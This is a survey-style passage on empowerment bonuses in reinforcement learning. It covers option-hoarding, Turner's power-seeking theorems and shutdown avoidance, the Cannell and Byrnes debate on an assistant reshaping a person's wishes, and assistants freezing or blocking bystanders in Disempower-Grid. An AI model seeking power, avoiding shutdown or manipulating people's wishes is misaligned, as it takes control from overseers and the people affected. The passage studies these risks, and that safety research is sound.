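- **Flying agent:** Blocks were only obstacles to this agent, so it dug out and destroyed those in the middle of the world. It often left the corners standing, because clearing them would have meant leaving its central position for little gain.
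- **Non-climbing agent:** This agent usually stayed on the surface and changed almost nothing. If it had dug a hole, it could not have climbed out again.

The climbing and flying agents each produced a world in which their own kind of body had more empowerment than the other. The same rule therefore led to quite different structures, depending on what each agent could do with them.

The non-climbing agent's empowerment score included all the positions it could have reached by digging, although digging would have lowered the score. The agent was keeping an option it had a lasting reason not to use, which is a small example of option-hoarding. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent can return to where it started.

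In another experiment, a stream of lava separated the climbing agent from most of its world. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. It compared only the states one action ahead, so it didn't plan to build a bridge. But carrying a block gave it more possible 15-step futures, and placing the block over the lava gave it even more.

### Why death scores zero

An agent that touched the lava could no longer move. Every later sequence of actions had the same result, so its empowerment was log₂ 1, or zero. Salge and colleagues did not need to add a penalty for dying, because a dead agent already had the lowest possible empowerment.

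They tested this with lava that spread across the world once every five turns. In about 50 trials, no agent died. Most built a small island and stood on it, some dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The agents living underground ended up with more freedom of movement than those on islands. However, each agent had an exact model of the world and could work out in advance that lava would immobilise it, whereas the curiosity-driven game-playing agents in the earlier experiments had to learn about danger by dying.

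Maximising empowerment favours survival but does not give it absolute priority. Suppose an agent is stuck in a corner where it scores 2.58 bits, and one risky jump would take it to open floor where it would score 3.70 bits. If the jump fails, the agent dies and scores zero from then on. Jumping gives the higher expected score if the chance of survival is above 2.58/3.70, or about 70 per cent, so the agent would accept a risk of death of almost 30 per cent for more room to move. An agent that adds up discounted scores over an endless future would accept the same risk, because the sum multiplies both expected scores by the same factor.

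The agent does not necessarily keep away from danger either. Suppose one of the cells next to it is a pit with no way out. One step ahead, the pit still counts as one of the five cells the agent can reach, so the score stays at 2.32 bits. Two steps ahead, the pit blocks access only to the cell directly behind it, which leaves 12 reachable cells and lowers the score from 3.70 bits to 3.58. The score would drop to zero if the agent fell in, but standing next to the pit barely lowers it.

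Whether death has zero empowerment also depends on how the program handles it. In Jung and colleagues' taxi world, delivering the passenger ends the episode and moves the taxi to the centre, which raises the empowerment of the states just before delivery. If death always sent the agent back to a fixed starting point, it would also give the agent one more place it could choose to go. In a corner, this would raise the one-step score from log₂ 3 to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With a restart in a random place, the agent can't control where it ends up. Mohamed and Rezende used random restarts in a simulation where a predator chased the agent, and their agent learned to escape.

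### Horizon, sensors and actions

Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as universal because the formula is the same for every task and body. The designer still has to choose how far ahead to look, what the agent can sense and which actions to include, and the results depend heavily on these choices.

The clearest example is a box on an otherwise empty floor, which Klyubin and colleagues examined in 2005 with a horizon of five steps. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. The box changes the score as follows:

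| Box | Agent senses the box | Agent does not sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in place | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Can be pushed | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so the agent scores slightly lower near it. A box that the agent can push and sense raises the score by up to 1.86 bits, because the agent can choose among about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent cannot sense the box, pushing it does not change the score.

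The box affects an agent's score only if the agent can reach it within the horizon. An agent more than five cells away cannot, so its score is the same as on an empty floor. In the lava experiment, agents likewise spent the first turns moving and digging much as they would have without lava, because the spreading lava cut off few of the positions within their horizon. With a longer horizon, the lava would affect their scores sooner, but they would have to evaluate many more action sequences.

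The formula gives equal weight to all differences the agent can sense, whether or not they matter to anyone. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal living in total darkness. If sensors use up resources, maximising empowerment would remove its eyes. But if the animal could produce a flash its eyes could detect, it would keep both, even if the flash served no other purpose. A panel of 16 buttons, each lighting a different pattern of lamps, could cause the same problem for a robot. The panel would give the robot at least 4 bits of empowerment one step ahead, compared with 2.32 bits on an open floor where it can move freely.

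Designers can direct the agent by choosing its sensors, and this choice can partly replace a task reward. Salge and colleagues counted only the positions of their block-world agents, so the agents built things that improved their mobility. Salge and colleagues suggest that sensors for the surrounding blocks would give agents a reason to build other structures.

*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent has less empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it cannot predict accurately. Agents in the paper's simulations avoided collisions for this reason alone, since they received no separate reward for keeping their distance.

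### A bonus that does not run out

Salge and colleagues (2013) describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity. Empowerment is meant to identify good states once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, and it gives the agent no reason to learn for the sake of learning. An agent that knows little about the world but already has a high empowerment score can stay where it is, while a curious agent would keep exploring.

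An empowerment-maximising agent can avoid places it ought to explore because it knows too little about them. If its model of an unfamiliar room is poor, the results of its actions there will look random, so it will estimate that the room offers little empowerment. Salge and colleagues note that the agent would do better in the long run to explore such a place and improve its model. Jung and colleagues, however, use empowerment to guide exploration and report that it can lead an agent to the goal without a search of the whole environment. They tested this on control tasks where the goal is also a state of high empowerment, so the result need not carry over to tasks where it is not.

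Empowerment also does not gradually fade with repeated visits, as a count-based bonus does. If an agent stands on one cell of open floor for 10,000 steps, its one-step empowerment stays at 2.32 bits, and scaling the bonus by a constant β does not make it fade. Empowerment there falls only if the agent loses some control, for example because a door closes or a motor breaks.

In practice, the variational estimate of empowerment usually starts too low, because the network cannot yet infer the agent's actions, and rises as the network improves. A prediction-error bonus instead shrinks as its model improves. An agent trained on the empowerment estimate may therefore earn its largest bonus at the end of training, when a lifetime novelty bonus would have almost disappeared.

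## Does rewarding options lead an agent to hoard them or to take power?

Using one option often closes others. Someone who spends her savings on a house can no longer spend them on a boat. An agent rewarded for having options may therefore have a reason never to use them. This is option-hoarding, which means acquiring or guarding options without using them. A mild case would be the taxi that could keep its empowerment high by waiting at the destination with the passenger still on board. A more serious worry is that an agent could gain options by taking control away from people.

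### A hall with eight doors

An agent is in a hall with eight doors, each leading to a cell it cannot leave. At each step, it can stay in the hall or go through a door. These choices lead to nine different outcomes, so its one-step empowerment in the hall is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Inside a cell, its empowerment is zero.

If empowerment is the only reward, the agent stays in the hall forever. Now put a single task reward, T, in one of the cells. An agent with discount factor γ and bonus weight β will go and get it only if

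$$T > \frac{3.17\,\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

The right-hand side is the value of the future bonuses the agent would give up by leaving. With β = 0.1, T has to exceed 3.17 at γ = 0.9 and 31.7 at γ = 0.99, so an agent that gives more weight to the future needs a larger reward to leave. Without the bonus, any positive reward would be enough. Adding eight doors that lead only to empty, useless cells would still raise the hall's score to 4.09 bits and the threshold at γ = 0.99 to 40.9.

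If the cell gives a task reward at every step instead of just once, the agent leaves whenever that reward is above 0.317 per step, whatever its discount factor. Hoarding is therefore most likely when the bonus continues indefinitely but the agent receives the task reward only once.

Hoarding also requires a choice that the agent can't reverse within the horizon. If the doors open from both sides, the agent can reach all nine places within two steps from anywhere, so two-step empowerment is 3.17 bits in the hall and in every cell, and the agent has no reason to avoid the cells. But one-step empowerment is only 1 bit in a cell, where the agent can stay or return to the hall, so a designer who used the shorter horizon would still give the agent a reason to remain in the hall.

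### Settling down

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) reports agents settling in this way. An empowerment-maximising agent was placed in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. It used energy at every step and could no longer move if it ran out. With a horizon of five steps, it favoured the middle of a room, from which it could reach many places. It repeatedly went to the food when its energy was low, ate only to preserve its options, and returned to the middle. A similar agent balanced a pole on a cart, as in the earlier experiments.

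They compared it with an agent of their own design that earns a reward for using its options. If its policy π chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the simplest version earns

$$-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

so it does best by varying its actions while staying out of places where it would have no choice. This agent visited all four rooms and swung the pole from side to side.

In the hall with one-way doors, this second agent would not hoard its options. Solving its equations for the hall gives a 28 per cent chance of leaving at each step with γ = 0.9, or 5 per cent with γ = 0.99. But rewarding the use of options gives the agent no reason to prefer one door over another, so it would choose at random and end up in a cell where it had no more choices.

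The empowerment agents in this comparison were greedy and looked at most five steps ahead, so the comparison does not show that every empowerment agent would settle in one room. An agent with a longer horizon might settle somewhere else, such as near a doorway, but it would still have little reason to leave once it had found the best place within reach.

Some programs reward the information that the agent's actual choices carry to its next observation, instead of the most they could carry. An agent that always stayed in the hall would earn nothing from this version, because its choices would never vary. But Belikov observes that an agent rewarded this way could still remain in a small area with many states to switch between. For example, an agent that moves at random among nine rooms, each connected to all the others, earns 3.17 bits per step. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, where it can only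 step forward, step back or stay, it earns at most half as much, 1.58 bits. Belikov's point follows from the formula and is not an experimental result.

### Options as a means

Most people value options mainly for what they can do with them. A traveller who hasn't chosen a destination is better off at a large station than at a country bus stop, but once she has chosen, she gets on a train. The usual argument about power in AI safety is that an AI system might seek options for the same reason, since money, influence or protection from being shut down would help it with almost any goal. This pattern is known as instrumental convergence.

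Alexander Turner and colleagues made part of this argument mathematical in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their measure, POWER, is the value an agent could achieve from a state, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here R is a reward function representing one possible goal, and V*_R is the total discounted reward under the best policy for that goal. Subtracting R(s) excludes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

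In the hall with one-way doors, suppose each of the nine places gives a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. From the hall, the agent can choose the best of the nine, whose reward averages 0.9. In a cell, it gets only that cell's reward, which averages 0.5. POWER is therefore 0.9 in the hall and 0.5 in a cell. Eight more doors would raise the hall's POWER only to 0.94, because the best of nine places is already likely to have a high reward.

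For an agent with one particular goal, the best place is one of the cells in eight cases out of nine. The agent then goes there immediately, even though this lowers its POWER, because it no longer needs its other options. An agent with an empowerment bonus also has to weigh the loss of the bonus, so it may stay in the hall when the task alone would make it leave.

The theorem is about choices between a larger and a smaller set of options. Suppose the agent is at a fork, with the hall on the right and a single sealed cell on the left. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the cell and the hall makes right better, because the agent can stay in the hall and collect what it would have earned in the cell. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right, and in this sense keeping options open is optimal for "most" reward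 functions. In this example, if all ten places are equally likely to have the highest reward and the agent is very patient, it should go right nine times out of ten.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states this result on the condition that no other action at the fork leads into either region. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that the necessary symmetries exist in many environments where someone can shut the agent down. Shutdown, like the sealed cell, keeps the agent in one state forever, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

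These results apply to optimal policies, and a trained network may be far from optimal. The theorem also counts reward functions regardless of which ones designers would choose. A designer who adds an empowerment bonus has chosen a reward that gives the agent a reason to keep its options open, whether or not they help with the task.

### From options to domination

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that theorems like Turner's support predictions of catastrophe. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people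 and the law.

He raises five general objections to such theorems:

- They often prove something weaker than the claim about catastrophe, such as a preference for keeping options open.
- They treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity, but model them too simply to represent reasons against doing so.
- They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents.
- They do not show that the dangers would survive simple technical fixes.
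- They leave out moral understanding and motivation.

The third objection is weaker against an empowerment bonus, because the designer has deliberately rewarded the agent for having options. The first objection still applies, because an agent that never leaves a hall is useless for the task but isn't taking anything from anyone.

Taking power becomes attractive when other people make the results of the agent's actions less certain. Suppose a person steps into a doorway at random half the time, and the agent can either stay where it is or try to pass. A blocked attempt has the same result as staying. The agent's empowerment is 0.32 bits, but it would rise to 1 bit if the agent locked the person out. The bonus would reward the agent for doing so even if it had no use for the next room.

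In most of the empowerment experiments described so far, agents had no way to restrain anyone. The agents that met unpredictable others kept their distance. Whether an agent would learn to lock people out depends on what actions it has, how far ahead it plans and what the task reward or any penalties discourage.

In 2025, Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi made the broader claim that an idealised universal agent, which has unlimited computing power like the knowledge-seeking agents, maximises a variational form of empowerment. If so, such an agent would seek control for its own sake even if no designer added a bonus.

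The hall shows why that conclusion does not follow for ordinary empowerment. An agent that knows which cell has the highest reward goes straight to it, and its empowerment falls from 3.17 bits to zero. The version based on its actual choices is also zero, because the agent is certain to choose one door. The claim could still hold for a specially defined quantity, or while the agent is learning which action is best, but it gives little reason to expect a pure reward maximiser to hoard options it no longer needs.

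### Penalising control

If an empowerment bonus can encourage power-seeking, a designer might try penalising empowerment instead. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a way to keep an agent out of positions where it could do great damage.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses penalizing empowerment to limit an agent's influence, but notes that empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much its actions matter. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives the agent at most one bit of empowerment, because it can only press the button or leave it alone. Someone who writes down everything the agent does gives it a high score, although the notes may affect nobody. The penalty could also encourage damage. For example, an agent might break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it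 later.

In the hall, a large enough penalty would make the agent rush into the nearest cell, whatever its task, to get rid of options instead of hoarding them.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020, avoids some of these problems by penalising changes in what the agent is able to achieve. The designer gives the program several auxiliary goals, and the program estimates how well the agent could achieve each one after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty grows with the average size of the difference, whether the action raises or lowers the agent's ability.

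For example, an action might raise the achievable value of one auxiliary goal from 4 to 9 and lower that of another from 6 to 5. The absolute changes are 5 and 1, which average 3, so with a weight of 0.5 the agent loses 1.5 from its task reward. The agent would now be penalized for breaking the vase if one of the goals required it intact, and for gaining access to a power station if that made several of the goals much easier.

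The method still measures what the agent could do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that such measures can miss a person's loss of influence. If an assistant always decides which door opens, every room may remain accessible while the person's choices no longer make any difference.

### Empowering people instead

Another approach keeps the bonus positive but changes whose options it measures. In one experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent could open or close a fence around a randomly moving pet. When the agent was rewarded equally for variety in what happened and variety in its own actions, it left the fence open nearly all the time, compared with about half the time when it was rewarded only for variety in its actions. They call this a basic form of altruism, but the calculation did not include the pet's wishes, so the agent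 would have had the same reason to release a ball that rolled about at random.

Jacob Cannell makes a much more ambitious case in his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He starts from instrumental convergence, arguing that people with different ultimate goals would nearly all benefit in the long run from health, knowledge, wealth and influence. In his view, a powerful AI system could therefore help people by increasing their empowerment, without needing a detailed model of human values. Cannell also expects capable systems to need models of themselves and others anyway, so the difference between a selfish system and a helpful one could come down to whose empowerment it maximises.

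He accepts that even a system designed to empower people could begin by gathering power for itself, because it needs resources and abilities of its own before it can do much for anyone else. Helpful and selfish systems would therefore follow similar plans at first, and observers might not be able to tell them apart by their behaviour.

Cannell cites early tests by Franzmeyer and colleagues, who rewarded an assistant for increasing the choices available to another agent, the leader. In a small grid, the assistant opened a door for the leader. If it planned far enough ahead, it also moved out of the way so the leader could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, it in effect hoarded options for the leader by blocking the tunnel, because going in would have reduced the leader's choices.

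The safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this problem in reply to Cannell. He argued that an AI system that wanted him to be empowered would want him to accumulate resources but never spend them, and would also want him to *want* that. He compared two cases. In one, the system gathers resources on Monday and hands them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, so that from Tuesday the person is better at gathering resources. Byrnes did not see how a formula for empowerment would favour the first case over the second.

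The hall example makes his worry more precise. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for a person's empowerment, and she wants to go through a door. Locking all the doors would reduce her score to zero, so an accurate calculation discourages it. But empowerment depends on what she could do, regardless of what she wants. If the assistant persuades her never to leave, the score stays at 3.17 bits. The formula doesn't penalize the assistant for changing her wishes, and doing so protects its bonus.

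Byrnes also questioned whether an AI system would learn a concept of empowerment that still made sense in unfamiliar situations, since he himself had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle. He was also unsure whether training would produce the intended motive, because a system that finds human helplessness unpleasant might help people, but it could also avoid thinking about them or stop counting them as people.

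Cannell conceded that long-term empowerment favours saving over spending. He suggested adjusting the discount rate to match human preferences and using learned human values for the short term, which is why the title says "almost". On brainwashing, he replied that a system more capable than humans could more easily generate wealth itself than turn people into better earners. That may be true, but the system would still have an incentive to stop people from spending what they have.

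In a later exchange, Cannell proposed aiming for human empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048, after which the system's objective would not depend on how people used it. Byrnes agreed that a stable goal of this kind would avoid the specific problem he had raised. After that date, people could use up their options without the system opposing them. If the target date kept moving into the future, the system would always have a reason to oppose purchases, because each one reduces what people will have later. The fixed date does not protect people's wishes before it arrives, so Cannell relied on other safeguards, including limits on how far the system may change the people it is supposed to empower.

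Practical methods for empowering a user are much more modest. Du and colleagues tested one in 2020 with a copilot that helped a player land a simulated spacecraft. They rewarded the copilot for both the task and the player's empowerment. If the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, since a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground. Cannell attributes this to a short horizon. He argues that a pilot with limited fuel and a life to lead after the mission would keep more options by landing than by hovering. His answer works for this game, but it treats landing as a way to get more options, and people may also want to make choices that really do leave them with fewer.

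Myers and colleagues developed a version for larger environments in *Learning to assist humans without inferring rewards* (2024). Their assistant tries to let the user reach a wide range of future states and to make the user's actions strongly influence which state occurs. It does not have to work out what the user intends, which helps when intentions are hard to infer but leaves it no direct way to recognise when the user has finished choosing.

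### What happens to the bystander

An assistant that gives one person more options may take options away from another. Yang and colleagues tested this in a set of grid worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each world is a five-by-five grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square. When one of them reaches it, that person earns 1 point and a new goal appears elsewhere. Boxes block both the user and the bystander.

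The researchers trained two kinds of assistant. One earned a reward for the user's empowerment, while the other inferred the user's current goal and acted on it. Neither earned anything for helping or harming the bystander. They then measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps and counted the bystander as disempowered if it was lower than under an assistant that acted at random.

They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

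| What the assistant could do | Empowering the user | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The harm took different forms. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It did this when maximising the user's empowerment but not when inferring the user's goal. Assistants that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow passage and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there.

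The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps made the largest difference. Goal-inferring assistants repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. Because a freeze lasted as long as the horizon, a bystander that had just been frozen had no influence over the measured outcome.

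For empowerment-maximising assistants, the rate was 31 per cent with no freezing action and 27 per cent with it. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the two figures, so the freezing action had no clear effect. The researchers attribute this to the program already assuming a randomly moving bystander when it calculated the user's empowerment, so there was less reason to freeze the bystander. The doorway example suggests that this would not hold everywhere. If an unpredictable person often blocked the user's path, freezing that person out of the way would increase the user's empowerment.

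The rates also depend on the choice of comparison, because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the standard that the trained assistant has to meet. Neither kind of assistant reliably protected a third person in the experiment. But it covered only tiny grids in which the user and bystander follow fixed rules, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often assistants would fail to protect someone in an office or a hospital.

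Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They generated another 110 layouts, and an assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The joint objective also significantly reduced the user's task reward. Disempowerment was much more common in the new layouts than in the main experiment, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

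A simple sum can also hide a large loss to someone who had little to begin with. If the user goes from 4 bits to 6 while the bystander drops from 2 to 1, the total rises by 1. In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed an objective that combines measures of people's long-term ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, giving extra weight to people with less power. For instance, if the objective added up base-2 logarithms of the scores, the user's gain would count for about 0.58 and the bystander's loss for 1, so the assistant would avoid the action. Heitzig and Potham also recommend maximising the objective only softly, so that the system favours better actions without always pushing the measure as high as it will go. The designer still has to decide how much one person's loss should count against another's gain, and whose options to include.

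## How does a bonus distort the task policy, and how can the two be kept apart?

A bonus can make an agent worse at its own task even if it harms no bystander. Suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every step gives a bonus of b. An agent that walks straight to the goal in 10 steps earns 1 + 10b, while one that wanders until time runs out earns 100b. Wandering earns more if b is greater than 1/90, or about 0.011. At b = 0.02, the direct route earns 1.2 and wandering earns 2.

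An agent that can keep track of time can do even better by wandering for 90 steps and then walking to the goal, which earns 1 + 100b. Without discounting, this beats the direct route for any positive b. With a discount factor γ, each step of delay makes the task reward worth less, so delay increases the return only if b exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 at γ = 0.99. The agent still reaches the goal every time, so a designer who measured only its success rate would not notice the distortion.

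The example holds b fixed. A lifetime bonus should shrink as the agent learns, and the distortion should shrink with it, but training may end before that happens.

### Evidence from games and simulated robots

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several bonuses on the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and trained every agent for 200 million frames. Their baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one.

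The bonuses clearly helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where pseudo-counts with the older density model reached about 5,000 points and ε-greedy did badly. On five of six other hard-exploration games, the agents with bonuses did no better than the baseline. On easier games, pseudo-counts lowered the score on all but one, while random network distillation and the curiosity module only matched the baseline. Tuning on a single game may have hurt all the bonuses on the other games, and the distillation agent lacked other techniques that its inventors had found important.

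In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in a larger comparison of agents trained with and without a distillation bonus on 61 Atari games. Averaged over the games, an agent with the bonus had a 49 per cent chance of outscoring one without it (95 per cent confidence interval, 46 to 52). The effect varied widely between games, with the bonus helping greatly on *Montezuma's Revenge* and hurting on *James Bond*.

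Choosing a better weight for each game did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried several weights on a subset of games and found none that worked consistently. In *James Bond*, a large weight did better than a small one, even though exploration in that game is supposed to be easy.

They also built a small map to isolate the distraction. The agent receives a task reward of 1 for every step it stands on a spot at the top. At the start of each episode, the program scatters dots at new positions along a corridor at the bottom, which keeps the distillation bonus there from fading. Agents with the bonus did worse than agents without it because the corridor was an easier source of reward.

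The bonus can also persist until the end of training in environments without such a trap. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, tracked the distillation bonus in two simulated tasks, a maze for a four-legged robot and an object-moving task for a robotic hand. The bonus did not fall to zero in either task, and in the maze it rose during training. They argue that realistic training budgets are too small for an agent to explore a large environment fully, so the bonus still biases the policy when training stops.

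In one illustration of the bias, an agent must move a point past a wall to a goal. The recorded examples the agent learns from all go over the wall, but the route underneath is shorter. Without a bonus, the agent stays close to the recorded route. With a large count-based bonus, it explores widely and sometimes reaches the goal by going underneath, but the policy that maximizes task reward plus bonus does not head for the goal. By then the agent has collected enough data to learn how to solve the task well, even though its current policy does not solve it well.

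### Changing the weight during training

The simplest remedy is to lower the bonus weight on a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues found that this worked better than a constant weight, but a fixed schedule cannot adapt when a particular game needs more exploration. They therefore developed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which adjusts the weight according to the agent's results.

EIPO looks for the policy π that earns the most combined reward among those that earn as much task reward as possible:

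$$\max_{\pi} J_{\text{both}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

Here J is the expected discounted return. Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so the program trains another policy on task reward alone and compares the two. It enforces the constraint with a multiplier α, which changes the reward for the mixed policy to

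$$(1+\alpha)\, r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{bonus}}$$

The program raises α when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, and lowers α when the mixed policy earns more, because exploration has then found something useful. In the wandering example with b = 0.02, going straight to the goal earns (1 + α) + 0.2, so it beats wandering until time runs out once α is above 0.8.

An agent trained with EIPO had a 65 per cent chance of outscoring one trained on task reward alone, compared with 49 per cent for an agent trained with the ordinary bonus. It had a 59 per cent chance of outscoring one trained with the fixed schedule. In most games α rose over time, consistent with a schedule, but in *Carnival* it fell late in training, when the score jumped. On the games where the ordinary bonus already helped, EIPO did about as well as that bonus, so its gains on other games did not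 make it worse at difficult exploration.

The method needs a second policy, and its approximations assume that the two policies stay similar. It also replaces the bonus weight with two other settings, the starting value of α and how fast α changes. With distillation, the same values worked across all 61 games, but the gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues switched to the curiosity module.

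### One policy to explore and one to do the task

Training two separate policies removes the need to balance the task reward and the bonus within one. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, trained an exploration policy on the sum of the two rewards and let it choose all the actions during training. A separate task policy, which is the one the designer deploys, learned from the same experience but received only the task reward.

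One test of this used a hallway where exploration can conflict with the task. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal to the right and another 1 for every 10 steps it stays there. In some versions, the hallway continues beyond the goal, so a novelty bonus draws the agent past it. In a second environment, a grid called DeepSea, the reward is in the far corner and exploration leads towards it.

On a small DeepSea grid, two of the three decoupled methods came close to the best possible score with almost any bonus weight from 0.01 to 100. In the hallway, very large and very small weights still prevented learning. On some of the harder tasks, the decoupled agents needed up to 40 per cent fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents to reach high scores. But the decoupled method based on DQN averaged about zero or less in every version of the hallway.

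Schäfer and colleagues attribute much of this instability to the mismatch between the two policies. The task policy has to learn from actions that it would not have chosen itself. Two of the methods correct for this by multiplying each update by

$$\frac{\text{probability of the action under the task policy}}{\text{probability of the action under the exploration policy}}$$

If the task policy would take an action half the time and the exploration policy takes it a tenth of the time, the weight is 5. If the exploration policy takes it once in a thousand times, the weight is 500, and a single lucky or unlucky step can dominate an update.

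A penalty for differences between the policies reduced these swings, but it also limits how far the policies can be separated. The task policy may pick up some of the explorer's wandering, and the explorer may explore too little. When Chen and colleagues adapted the method with a penalty that kept the explorer close to the task policy, it lost almost all the benefit of the bonus on games that need exploration. Its average score on those games, relative to task-only training, was 1.54, compared with 385 for training on the ordinary sum of rewards.

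In another experiment, Schäfer and colleagues trained the exploration policy on the bonus alone. It never scored well on DeepSea, but the task policy still learned to solve the grid from the exploration policy's experience. An agent can thus learn a task from the experience of another agent that is not rewarded for that task, as long as the experience includes the events needed to learn it.

### Retraining after exploration

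Mark and colleagues take the separation further by training the final policy only after exploration has ended. Their method, offline retraining, has three stages:

1. The program trains an exploration policy on recorded data, using the task reward plus a bonus.
2. This policy acts in the environment and keeps learning from both rewards, while the program stores everything that happens.
3. The program trains a new policy from scratch on all the stored data, using only the task reward.

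The new policy has to learn pessimistically, using an algorithm that avoids relying on high value estimates for actions the data barely cover. An agent that learns only from stored data can't correct a mistaken estimate by trying the action, as an agent that is still acting could, so errors can compound. When Mark and colleagues used an ordinary algorithm for the third stage, its value estimates grew out of control and it learned nothing useful from the same data.

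On six tasks with a robotic hand or a simulated kitchen, retraining raised the average score of one base algorithm from 66.7 to 84.3, a gain of 26 per cent, and that of another from 65.6 to 75, a gain of 14 per cent. The score for moving an object with the hand rose from 23 to 61 with the first algorithm, but the score for one of the kitchen tasks fell from 85 to 71.6 with the second.

A neural network that has fitted its early experience too closely may learn poorly later, so retraining it from scratch can help even if the reward stays the same. To check for this effect, Mark and colleagues also retrained a policy from scratch with the distillation bonus still in its reward. It did much worse than the policy trained on task reward alone, which is good evidence that the bonus itself was distorting the result.

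The new network also inherits no weights from the explorer, so it can pick up exploratory habits only from the data. This approach requires a second round of training, and the results can depend on the training settings. Where reward was rare, the program also had to train the new policy on the successful steps more often. Retraining needs no further interaction with the environment, so the extra computation may be worthwhile for a robot, because every trial takes time and wears out parts.

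### Many weights, or taking turns

A designer can train a range of exploration policies instead of just one. Never Give Up, an agent that DeepMind published in 2020, does this with a single neural network that takes the bonus weight as an input. One policy has a weight of zero and learns only the task. The others explore to different degrees, and all of them can learn from the shared experience. If each step in the wandering example gave a bonus of 1, a policy with a weight of 0.005 would go straight to the goal and one with a weight of 0.02 would wander, but both would supply data for the zero-weight policy.

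Agent57, its successor from the same year, added a mechanism that chooses which policy in the family acts, based on the task reward each has recently earned. It also used separate networks to estimate the two kinds of reward. It was the first agent to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, but it needed tens of billions of frames of experience. Setting the weight input to zero switches the agent to its task policy without retraining. The exploratory policies remain in the network, however, and anyone can bring them back by changing the input.

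*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues, 2019) trained one policy only on the task reward and another only on a bonus. A scheduler divided each episode into up to eight parts and picked one of the two at random to act in each. Both policies learned from all the experience, whichever one was acting. The task policy therefore had some data from its own actions, unlike a purely decoupled task policy.

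Alternating between the task and exploration policies helped most when small rewards distracted the agent from a large one. In one maze, a corridor near the start contained apples worth 0.05 each, while the far end of another held a reward of 1. Agents trained on the sum of task reward and bonus often settled for the apples. The scheduled agent found the large reward in all three runs, since it could ignore the apples whenever the exploration policy chose its actions.

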